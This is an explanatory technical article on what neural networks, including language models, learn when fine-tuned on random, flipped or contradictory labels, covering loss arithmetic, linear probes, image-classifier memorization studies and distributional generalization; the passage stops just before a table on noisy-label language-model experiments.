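# What Language Models Learn When Fine-Tuned on Random or Contradictory Labels

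## Random labels, contradictory labels and three things a model could learn from them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text. They usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the output the developers want, called the label. A label can be the answer to a question, a category, a choice between two replies, or a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe".

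Labels contain mistakes, and two people may label the same example differently. Researchers also corrupt labels on purpose, sometimes choosing every label by coin flip, regardless of the input. Training on such data still changes the model, because it adjusts the network to fit whatever labels it receives. The model may learn to give every possible answer equal probability, learn how often each answer occurs in the data, or memorize the label of each example. Much of the difference between these outcomes can be derived from the arithmetic of training, without experiments.

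### Fine-tuning and its loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the network computes a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Any question with a short list of answers fits this format. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, recast sentiment classification as next-token prediction. They give the model a text that stops where "positive" or "negative" would come next, and compare the probabilities of the two words. A yes/no question works the same way. If we ignore the small probability assigned to other tokens, the probability of "yes", q, fully describes the model's response to the question.

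Training also needs a measure of error, and for language models it is the cross-entropy loss. On a single example with a single label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label:

loss = −ln(probability of the label)

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model gave the label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605, so a confident mistake adds much more loss than an uncertain prediction. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the average loss on a batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and fine-tuning often runs for several epochs.

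Fine-tuning on questions and answers uses the same loss function as pretraining, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains, but it usually masks the prompt, so only the response tokens count toward the loss. In a yes/no dataset, this leaves one informative token per example, and the model learns about the questions only through that token. The adjustments to the model are also typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore makes small changes to a model that already knows a lot, which is one reason why results for networks trained from scratch may not apply to it.

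### Four ways for labels to go wrong

Suppose a researcher labels each question by flipping a coin once, then shows the model the same label in every epoch. These fixed random labels contain no information about the input, but a model with enough capacity can memorize them because they never change.

The researcher could also flip the coin again each time the question appears. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) randomly picked either the correct response or a wrong one in each epoch and fine-tuned a model on it. With redrawn labels, a question labeled "yes" in one epoch may be labeled "no" in the next, so a model gains nothing by storing either label. Fixed and redrawn labels are the ends of a continuum, since a researcher can keep each label for five or fifty epochs before redrawing it, and a label kept for the whole training run is fixed.

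Often only some of the labels in a dataset are wrong. The term "noise rate" can mean either the share of labels that are wrong or the share that were replaced at random. If a researcher flips 20% of the labels in a yes/no dataset, 20% are wrong. If the researcher instead replaces 20% with the results of fair coin flips, about half of the replacements are correct, so only about 10% of the labels are wrong. Unlike a fully random dataset, one with 20% of its labels flipped still contains a rule that holds for most examples and extends to new ones. A model that learned this rule and the noise rate would give the true answer 80% probability, for an average training loss of 0.500 nats. It could get a lower loss only by memorizing which examples were mislabeled.

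Finally, the same input can appear with several different labels. These contradictory labels arise when annotators disagree about an item, and a dataset can record them as hard or soft labels. A hard label gives a single answer, which *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) writes as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. A soft label divides the total of 1 among the classes. If seven of ten annotators vote "yes" and three vote "no", the dataset can contain ten hard labels, one soft label of 0.7 and 0.3, or only the majority verdict, a single hard "yes" that omits the three dissenting votes.

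### A thousand questions with random answers

Suppose we have 1,000 distinct yes/no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes". We ignore the true answers and randomly assign each question one label, with a 70% chance of "yes". In this example, 700 labels come out "yes" and 300 "no", and they stay fixed throughout training.

Before fine-tuning, a capable model gives the true answers. If it assigns each of them 95% probability, it agrees with the random labels half of the time, and its average loss is 1.52 nats. Assigning 50% to each label would reduce the loss to 0.69 nats, so training will move the model away from its confident answers. It could learn at least three things instead.

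One thing a model could learn is indifference, which means giving the possible answers about equal probability regardless of how often each appears in the labels. With q = 0.5 on every question, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

Another is a new output prior. The output prior is the distribution of answers that a model gives before it takes the particular question into account. If the model moves to q = 0.7 on every question, the average loss becomes

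−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats.

No other constant does better. Both responses are familiar baselines in machine learning. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, includes dummy classifiers that ignore the input. The "uniform" setting corresponds to indifference, and the "prior" setting returns the class frequencies of the training labels.

The remaining possibility is per-example lookup, in which the model reproduces the stored label of each training question without learning a rule that covers new ones. If it gives each of the 1,000 labels a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.010 nats. At 0.999 the loss is 0.001, and it approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. Lookup requires the network to store nearly all of the information in the labels, which totals 611 nats (about 881 bits), because no pattern connects the labels to the questions.

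Lookup gives the lowest loss, followed by the 70/30 prior and then indifference. Whether a real model gets as far as lookup depends on its capacity and on how long training continues. Indifference does not minimize the loss when the labels are split 70/30, so if a model did become indifferent on these questions, something other than the loss would have to explain it. Perhaps training stopped partway, or the model carried over a change it learned on other data.

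Fixed labels favour lookup if the model can manage it, but redrawing the labels each epoch favours learning the new prior. Each new label has a 70% chance of being "yes" regardless of the previous draw, so no model can expect an average loss below 0.611 nats, even with unlimited storage. A model that had stored the previous epoch's labels at 99% confidence would match only 58% of the new ones and have a loss of about 1.94 nats.

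More than one of the three answers can be true of the same model. It could memorize the labels of the 1,000 questions and answer "yes" 70% of the time on all other questions, or it could memorize the labels and still answer other questions correctly, as it did before fine-tuning.

### One prompt with conflicting labels

Lookup runs into a limit when a single prompt comes with different labels, because there is no one label to store. Let p be the share of "yes" among the labels for that prompt. The average loss is

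L(q) = −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

The slope of the loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the label share. With 70% "yes" labels, the minimum is again 0.611 nats, but now memorization cannot lower it. The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, so being too confident in the majority answer can produce a higher loss than giving both answers equal probability.

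The same result holds for any number of classes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, write the loss as a sum,

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Here p and q stand for whole distributions. H(p) is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how divided they are, and training cannot change it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the labels' distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

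This also works with hard labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that hard labels sampled from the vote shares have the same expected loss as one soft label made of those shares. They also have the same average gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment), q − p, where q is the model's probability for an answer and p is that answer's vote share. For a yes/no question, each "yes" label pushes the logit of "yes" up in proportion to 1 − q, and each "no" label pushes it down in proportion to q. At q = 0.7, seventy "yes" labels push up by 0.3 each and thirty "no" labels push down by 0.7 each. Both total 21, so they cancel and the probability stays at 0.7.

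At the optimum they share, a soft label produces no gradient, whereas the individual hard labels still produce gradients in opposite directions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give the size of this noise as 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. It is 0.42 for a 70/30 split and zero when the labels are unanimous, so hard labels add the most noise on the examples that divide the annotators most.

The equivalence also holds only on average and needs many labels per prompt. If just five annotators judge a prompt, drawn from a population split 70/30 in favor of "yes", there is a 17% chance that all five vote "yes". The dataset then contains only "yes" labels for that prompt, and the loss is lowest when the model is fully confident in "yes". With a single annotator, the share of "yes" labels is always 100% or 0%, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that person's verdict. The 1,000 questions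 with fixed random labels are the extreme case, with one label per input, and redrawing the labels amounts to adding more votes.

Real datasets contain many inputs that differ in wording but are alike in every way that matters. If two near-identical questions have opposite labels, a model that treats them as the same question does best by giving each label a probability of 50%. A model that distinguishes them can reach a lower loss by memorizing both labels. How readily a network distinguishes such inputs depends on its representations and training, so it can't be determined from the loss formula.

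### How to tell the three answers apart

With balanced labels, indifference and the new output prior both give 50/50 and a loss of 0.693 nats. An experiment in which a fair coin picks the labels therefore cannot distinguish a model that has become indifferent from one that has learned the label frequencies. Unbalanced labels can distinguish them if the imbalance is large enough. The two losses differ by only 0.005 nats when the labels are split 55/45, by 0.082 at 70/30 and by 0.368 at 90/10.

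Accuracy is a rougher guide than probabilities, since it depends on how one turns those probabilities into answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A model with the 70/30 prior outputs "yes" every time under greedy decoding and matches 70% of the training labels. Under sampling it outputs "no" three times in ten and matches only 58%. Greedy decoding also magnifies small preferences. If a model assigns the true answer a probability of 51% on every question, it is practically indifferent, but it scores 100% against the truth under greedy decoding.

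Outputs alone leave open what the network still contains. A model that gives 70% "yes" to everything may have lost its knowledge of the true answers, or it may retain that knowledge and no longer express it. Zhang and colleagues put the choice as one between erasing a capability and merely censoring the output. To investigate, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For the activations h at one layer, the probe computes

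prediction = softmax(W × h + b),

where W and b are parameters of the probe. The model itself stays as it was. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network.

For the 1,000 questions, a researcher can train one probe to predict the true answers, which tests whether the original knowledge has survived, and another to predict the random training labels, which tests for lookup. The researcher trains the second probe on the activations from some of the questions and checks it on the rest. If the model reproduces its stored labels, this probe should succeed near the output, because the model's last step is also a linear classifier. If the model has stored nothing, no probe can be expected to beat the 70% accuracy of always answering "yes".

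A probe has trainable parameters, however, so it can also memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check that uses fixed random labels. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random output and train the probe to predict these outputs, which it can learn only by memorizing. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Selectivity roughly indicates how much of the probe's performance on the real task is due to the model's activations.

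*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that high probe accuracy means the information is present, but the model may not use it. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the outputs change.

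For the 70/30 example, the pure form of each answer predicts the following, with accuracy measured against the random training labels under greedy decoding.

| | Training accuracy | Outputs on held-out questions | What a linear probe can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | About 50% | Near 50/50 on every question | No stored labels; the true answers, if only the output has changed |
| New output prior | 70% | Near 70% "yes" on every question | No stored labels; the true answers, if only the output has changed |
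| Per-example lookup | Near 100% | Much as before fine-tuning | The stored labels of training questions; probably the true answers too |

Held-out questions are of the same kind as the fine-tuning questions, but the model did not see them in fine-tuning. The entry for lookup is the least certain in the table because stored labels alone do not determine how a model answers held-out questions, and the model could combine lookup with either of the other two responses on them.

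### Why it matters for safety data

Safety training depends on labels of this sort. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference data with a request for help embezzling money and two replies, one that refuses and one that starts to explain. A label, usually from a person, marks which reply the model should prefer. Annotators often disagree about such items, and Singh and colleagues recommend several annotators by default for contested judgments, including those about safety and toxicity.

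Suppose that seven in ten annotators would want a model to refuse a borderline request, but the dataset records only one annotator's vote. An indifferent model would refuse the request about half of the time. A model that had learned only a new output prior would refuse it at the dataset's overall refusal rate, and would refuse harmless requests just as often. A model that had learned a lookup would repeat the recorded vote for that request, but might not if the wording changed slightly. A developer who wants the model to refuse this request 70% of the time and a harmless one 2% of the time needs its refusal rate to depend on the content of the request. That requires either several votes per request or a model that pools the votes on similar requests.

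## Image classifiers trained on entirely random labels

Researchers studied fixed random labels in image classifiers years before they tried them on large language models. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and gives a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". It usually trains with the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. Most of the networks in these experiments started from random weights, so they had no previously learned answers to keep or lose. The experiments mainly test how well a network can memorize each image's label, and what else it learns while doing so.

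### The experiment of 2016

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in two standard image collections, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, with a random class. They kept the random labels fixed and used the same training settings as for the true labels. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes.

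The CIFAR10 experiments used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters across the image. They also used multilayer perceptrons, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. These networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. The ImageNet experiments used the larger Inception V3. The table gives accuracies in percent for runs without explicit regularization (techniques that discourage a network from overfitting its training set).

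| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

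The networks did no better on new images than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the random labels taught them nothing that helped them classify new images. On the training images, they came close to perfect lookup, and the training loss fell to about zero. Because the ten CIFAR10 classes were equally likely, indifference and a new output prior would both have given each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Test accuracy doesn't show whether the networks spread probability evenly over the classes for new images or gave confident arbitrary answers, since both would score about 10% on CIFAR10.

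Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The loss was slow to start falling and then fell quickly. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and they started fitting these sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because photographs of the same class resemble each other, which makes it harder for a network to give them different labels.

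### What it meant for theories of capacity

Learning theorists had often explained good performance on new data by the limits of a model: if it cannot fit just any labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. One measure of such limits is the empirical Rademacher complexity. Take n inputs x₁ to xₙ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and find the function h, among all those that the model can represent, that agrees best with these labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many sets of coin flips:

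R = E[ max over h of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

It is near 0 if no function can do much better than guessing, and 1 if some function fits every possible labeling. A standard bound for two-class problems then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + R + 3 × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. The experiment suggests that R is about 1 for these networks. If the training error is zero, the upper bound on the test error is then 1.018, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions about two other classical tools, VC dimension and uniform stability.

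They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects each input to a single number and sorts the inputs by that number. It then gives each input a hidden unit that outputs zero for all earlier inputs. The first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so we can choose the output weights one at a time, each to correct the label of the next input. For CIFAR10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colors, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has. The construction is in effect a lookup table, and ordinary training does not necessarily find it.

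Regularization did not explain the good test results either. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Weight decay prevented the small AlexNet from fitting random labels, but every network trained on true labels without regularization still did far better than chance on new images.

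Later writers disagree about how much the experiment overturned. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that it shows the VC bounds are loose but does not contradict them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result is puzzling: if the networks' effective model class were simple, random labels should have produced a high training error, but they did not. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that simple linear models can also fit noisy labels perfectly and still generalize reasonably well. It attributes this to soft inductive biases, which make a model prefer some solutions without ruling out the rest. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had already found that a linear method without regularization could fit every training label of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and misclassify only 1.2% of new digits.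 A model's ability to memorize random labels is therefore weak evidence about what it will learn when the labels follow a rule.

### How real data and noise train differently

If a network stored every example separately, no example should be easier than any other. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this by training a perceptron for one epoch from 100 different starting points and counting how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With true labels, it consistently got many examples right and others wrong. With noise in place of the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. With random labels on real images, they varied much less than with true labels but still more than chance would predict, which suggests the network used some patterns the images shared.

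Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned function was by counting the validation images whose predicted class changed after a tiny change to the pixels. Networks trained on noise or random labels had many more such images than networks trained on real data, and in all three cases the number grew during training before leveling off. The networks thus began with simple functions and moved to more complicated ones. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels.

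Dropout slowed the memorization of random labels more than the other techniques tested, with little loss of performance on real data. This qualifies the 2016 result. Regularization may not prevent memorization in a long training run, but it affects how fast memorization happens, which in a short run can determine whether the network memorizes the labels at all.

### Pre-training on random labels

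Retraining a network on new data can also show what it has learned besides the labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels. They then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on 25,000 other images, with either true labels or new random ones. Because these images were new, the memorized labels could not help. Under some settings, the network still trained faster than one that started from scratch, on both true and random labels. However, its final test accuracy on true labels was lower.

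Part of such a speed-up can have a trivial cause, because training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights, which changes the effective learning rate of the next run. To remove this effect, Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights in each layer of VGG16 back to their original size before fine-tuning, and an advantage remained.

They traced much of it to an alignment between the weights and the data. A first-layer filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colors has 27 weights, and the network applies it to image patches of 27 numbers. The principal components of the patches are the directions in this 27-dimensional space along which the patches vary most, next most and so on. The filters also vary, so they have principal components too. The researchers proved that the two sets of components coincide after training on random labels if the inputs come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution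 centered on zero and the initial weights have no preferred direction. In matrix terms, the covariance matrices of the weights and the data have the same eigenvectors.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose we flip the sign of every input along one principal component. The distributions of the inputs and the initial weights stay the same, and random labels do not depend on the inputs, so the distribution of the trained weights must stay the same too. But the flip would reverse any correlation between the weights along that component and the weights along another, so the correlation must be zero. True labels can break this symmetry because they depend on the input, but Maennel and colleagues also saw the alignment with true labels, probably because a patch of nine pixels contains little information about the class of the whole image.

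To check that the alignment caused the speed-up, the researchers replaced the pre-trained filters of a small convolutional network with new random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters recovered almost all of the gain, so it cannot have come from anything the old ones had stored about particular images. The researchers then built filters directly from the principal components of the images, without training on random labels. After 100 training steps on true labels, test accuracy was 31% with ordinary random weights and 40% with three layers of constructed filters. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 53% and 56%.

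Pre-training on random labels can also slow later training. It slowed VGG16 when the researchers used 50 random classes instead of five, along with larger initial weights and fewer epochs. They trace the problem to the later layers, which had specialized in the first task. Many units in those layers stopped responding to most images soon after training switched to the new task, which left less usable capacity. In a smaller network, widening one layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm.

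Across 3,120 trained models, Maennel and colleagues found that pre-training on random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. The ImageNet evidence is weaker. In one of two sets of runs, only ResNet18 benefited, and the researchers had not rescaled its weights, so a change in the effective learning rate may explain the gain.

### Random labels with data augmentation

In the random-label runs above, the network generally saw the same version of each image in every epoch. Developers of image classifiers usually add data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or recolors an image each time it comes up. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) gave each image one fixed random label but showed the network a newly altered version each time. Their network had an encoder, usually the convolutional layers of ResNet18, followed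 by a small projector that produced the answer. To test the encoder, they classified each new image by a vote among the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar activations. This probe had the following accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | Untrained network | Random labels | Random labels with augmentation | True labels with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 40.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 91.3 |
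| CIFAR100 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 68.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 4.6 | 2.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, memorizing the labels made the features worse than those of an untrained network. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Near the input, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) also found that features learned from random labels contained less information than random features. These results are compatible with the faster training that Maennel and colleagues saw, because a probe tests fixed features, while fine-tuning changes all the weights.

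With augmentation, the encoder learned good features while the network as a whole still reproduced every random label. A linear probe on CIFAR10 gave almost the same result, 77.0%. The random labels became detectable only in the projector, where information about the true classes largely disappeared. This solution emerged slowly, with no improvement in the loss or the probe result for about 3,000 epochs.

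Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the result to the network's limited storage. It can store 50,000 labels, but not a separate label for every one of an almost unlimited number of altered images. When they gave each altered version its own random label, the network could not fit them all within the training budget. If all versions of an image share a label, the network can give them similar activations and store one label for the group. Features that survive cropping and recoloring also tend to separate the true classes.

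However, sharing a label is not enough. One control experiment replaced the altered versions of each of 1,000 images with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all given the original image's random label. The probe's accuracy was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation. With true labels, the different photographs gave higher accuracy than augmentation, 82.7% compared with 69.7%.

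The useful features therefore came from the alterations, which people had chosen because they don't change an image's class. Maennel and colleagues had avoided augmentation for this reason, calling it a weak supervisory signal. The closest equivalent in text would be many paraphrases of a question that share one random answer. Repeating the same prompt every epoch is more like the runs without augmentation.

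### Random labels as a measuring tool

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used random labels to study networks trained on true labels. They also gave each image a fixed random label and trained a linear probe, which they call a prediction head, alongside the network to predict that label. The head could succeed only if the network's activations distinguished individual images.

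The researchers tested a vision transformer, an image classifier with an architecture like that of language models, on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels. By the end of training, the head correctly predicted about 70% of the images' random labels. Heads scored almost 0% after the first of 12 layers and much higher after later ones. A head on an untrained network failed, and accuracy stayed at chance when the researchers reshuffled the labels every epoch. A larger head can recover more labels from the same kind of network, so the 70% does not measure how much of ImageNet the network had memorized. It does show that the late layers kept a lot of information about individual images, even though the network itself trained only on true labels.

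Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, test accuracy fell for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, partly because some test images duplicate training images. They suggest that memorization helps when a class has few examples, because a new image may resemble one remembered image more than it resembles the class as a whole. In line with this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they kept a large part of the data. In a version of ImageNet with some rare classes, the penalized network failed to learn those with fewer than 80 images.

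Applying the penalty to the last layer moved some of the memorization to earlier layers, and heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. Penalizing all 12 layers reduced memorization throughout but did not improve test accuracy.

The one test on text used the pretrained language model RoBERTa and a classification task from Yahoo! Answers. The heads' accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 12 and declined toward the output, and the penalty did not improve test accuracy. Language models may therefore not share image classifiers' tendency to memorize in their last layers.

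### How far "pure lookup" describes these networks

The k-nearest neighbors algorithm is a standard example of pure lookup. It stores all the training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the most similar ones. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared its decisions with those of neural networks, layer by layer. Only networks that had not overfitted behaved like nearest neighbors on new data. Networks that failed to generalize did not, and they memorized only in their last layers. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) also reports that the two differ qualitatively, because neural networks can memorize the same data in many different ways, whereas the training data and settings fully determine a nearest-neighbor model.

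The weights also differ from those of a network that has learned a rule. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), inner layers trained on true labels are low rank, meaning they act mainly along a few directions, while those trained on random labels have much higher rank. Training on either kind of label aligns the inner layers, but with random labels this alignment disappears as training continues.

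"Pure lookup" therefore describes these networks' answers on training images well, but is a poor account of how they produce them. The early layers learn image statistics unrelated to the labels, and the later layers use the resulting features to tell individual images apart. Whether those features are useful for anything else depends heavily on data augmentation.

Unlike these image classifiers, a pretrained language model starts with knowledge that it could lose. The damage to later layers in the runs without augmentation is one reason to expect that memorizing random answers would erase some of that knowledge. But a pretrained model probably already distinguishes most questions, so it may need to change very little to attach an arbitrary answer to each.

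## Training with some labels flipped: does the error rate carry over to new inputs?

Networks trained on entirely random labels do no better than guessing on new inputs. If only some labels are wrong, the rest still follow a rule, and a network that memorizes its training set learns both the rule and the mistakes. On new inputs, it might apply the rule every time, or it might make mistakes at the same rate as the training labels.

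### Mislabeled cats

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They replaced its ten classes with two labels, "animal" and "object", and changed each cat's label to "object" with a probability of 30%. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so about 3% of all labels were wrong. They then trained a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, until it reproduced every training label.

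The network labeled about 30% of new cats "object" and got other animals right about as often as before. Nothing in the labels marked cats as a group, so the network must have learned to separate them from other animals without that information. It would have made fewer errors, even against the noisy labels, by calling every cat an animal, since 70% of cats had the label "animal".

Other noise rates gave similar results. In a ten-class version, Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled one class as another with probability p and varied p from 0 to 1. The network's share of wrong answers on new images rose roughly in line with p. By contrast, a classifier that maximized accuracy on such data would never give the wrong class when p is below 50% and would always give it when p is above 50%.

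### Distributional generalization and feature calibration

A classifier generalizes in the usual sense if its error rate on new inputs is close to its error rate on the training inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal extend this to other statistics. Let T(x, ŷ) be a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an input x and the classifier's answer ŷ. It could be 1 when x is a cat and ŷ is "object", and 0 otherwise. A classifier has distributional generalization for a set of such functions if, for each of them,

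average of T(x, ŷ) over training inputs ≈ average of T(x, ŷ) over new inputs.

If T only records whether the answer is wrong, this is the usual definition of generalization. An interpolating classifier reproduces its training labels, including the wrong ones, so its answers on new inputs should statistically resemble those labels.

The match cannot hold for every conceivable T, so the researchers proposed a more exact conjecture, which they call feature calibration. Let L(x) be the group to which an input belongs, f(x) the classifier's answer and y the label. Then

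(L(x), f(x)) ≈ε (L(x), y).

≈ε means that no event's probability differs by more than ε between the two distributions. The conjecture covers any grouping that the same kind of network could learn with at least 1 − ε accuracy from the same number of examples. In the cat experiment, L is the original ten classes, and "object" is the answer for about 30% of cats in both distributions. This match is closer than the conjecture requires. Cats labeled "object" are 3% of all images, so with an ε of 0.05, it would allow anything from 0% to 8%.

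In the simplest case, all inputs form one group, and feature calibration means that each answer appears about as often on new inputs as in the training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal found this in a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest, for classifiers with test errors between 9% and 41%. Feature calibration also appears without added noise. AlexNet identifies the exact class of only 57% of ImageNet images, but it tells dogs from everything else 98% of the time. Terriers are 22.4% of the dogs, and the network labels 20.9% of dogs as terriers, though it is sometimes wrong about which ones are.

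The errors stay within a group only if the network can recognize that group. A fully connected network cannot reliably tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs even when it trains on correct labels, and its errors were not limited to cats. If annotators of a safety dataset mislabeled requests on one topic, a model that fit the labels exactly and could recognize the topic might repeat the mistakes on that topic alone, even though the topic is not itself a label.

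### How lookup can imitate a learned rate

The one-nearest-neighbor rule copies the label of the most similar training image and never estimates a rate. Suppose that the most similar training image to a new cat is another cat 98% of the time and some other animal 2% of the time. The rule then answers "object" with probability

0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.294.

The error rate carries over to new inputs because each new cat gets the label of one training cat, and 30% of the training cats are mislabeled.

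Nakkiran and Bansal prove feature calibration for the nearest-neighbor rule under one further assumption, that the training images that serve as neighbors are a representative sample to within some small δ. This excludes cases where a few mislabeled images are the nearest neighbors of most new ones. The two distributions then differ by at most ε + δ. For neural networks, feature calibration remains a conjecture supported by experiments. The researchers suggest that networks may resemble the nearest-neighbor rule in relying on nearby examples.

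Per-example lookup can therefore look like a learned output rate when answers are counted across many inputs, but the two differ on a single input. A network that had learned the rate would give every cat a 30% probability of "object", so its most probable answer would always be "animal". Nakkiran and Bansal counted only the most probable answers, so a learned rate cannot have produced the 30%. The network must have rated "object" as more probable for some cats and "animal" for others.

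Averaging over several neighbors reduces how much of the label error carries over to new inputs. With 30% of labels flipped independently, a majority vote among five neighbors of the same true class is wrong 16% of the time, and a vote among 25 is wrong 2%. Ensembles, which combine the votes of separately trained networks, also violate feature calibration and come closer to the most accurate answer.

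Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, had earlier proposed that a network's errors on new images follow the same pattern as the errors in its training labels. If labels flip between two classes at rate ε, this implies an accuracy of 1 − ε against the true labels and (1 − ε)² + ε² against new labels with the same noise. At ε = 0.3, these are 70% and 58%. Their CIFAR-10 experiments agreed closely with the formulas, even with 70% of labels flipped. In that case, data augmentation kept the network from reproducing more than 58% of its training labels, so the error pattern may carry over without complete memorization.

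Theorists call overfitting benign if memorized mistakes do no harm on new inputs, catastrophic if they reduce performance to guessing, and tempered if the damage lies in between. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for the smallest network that fits the training data exactly, and for a network drawn at random from all those that do. If each label is flipped independently with probability ε, the error against noisy labels is close to 2ε(1 − ε), which agrees with the formula of Chen and colleagues. These networks have binary weights and do not come from ordinary training, so the proof doesn't directly apply to a fine-tuned language model.

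Nakkiran and Bansal followed a WideResNet throughout training and found that its errors on new images grew in step with the number of wrong labels it reproduced on the training images. If training stops when a network has fitted only a few of its wrong labels, the network should therefore make few extra mistakes on new inputs. This matters for language models because fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs.

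### Three language models with flipped labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (about 500 million) and Llama-2-7B (about 7 billion). In the sentiment task, the researchers fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 10,000 Yelp reviews labeled positive or negative, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. They then tested each model on 1,000 correctly labeled reviews, using greedy decoding.

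If a model with accuracy a reproduced a noise rate r on new reviews, its accuracy would become

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r.

The second term covers reviews that the model would have misjudged, but where a flip makes the answer right. The last row of the table applies this formula to a model with 94% accuracy. All figures are percentages.

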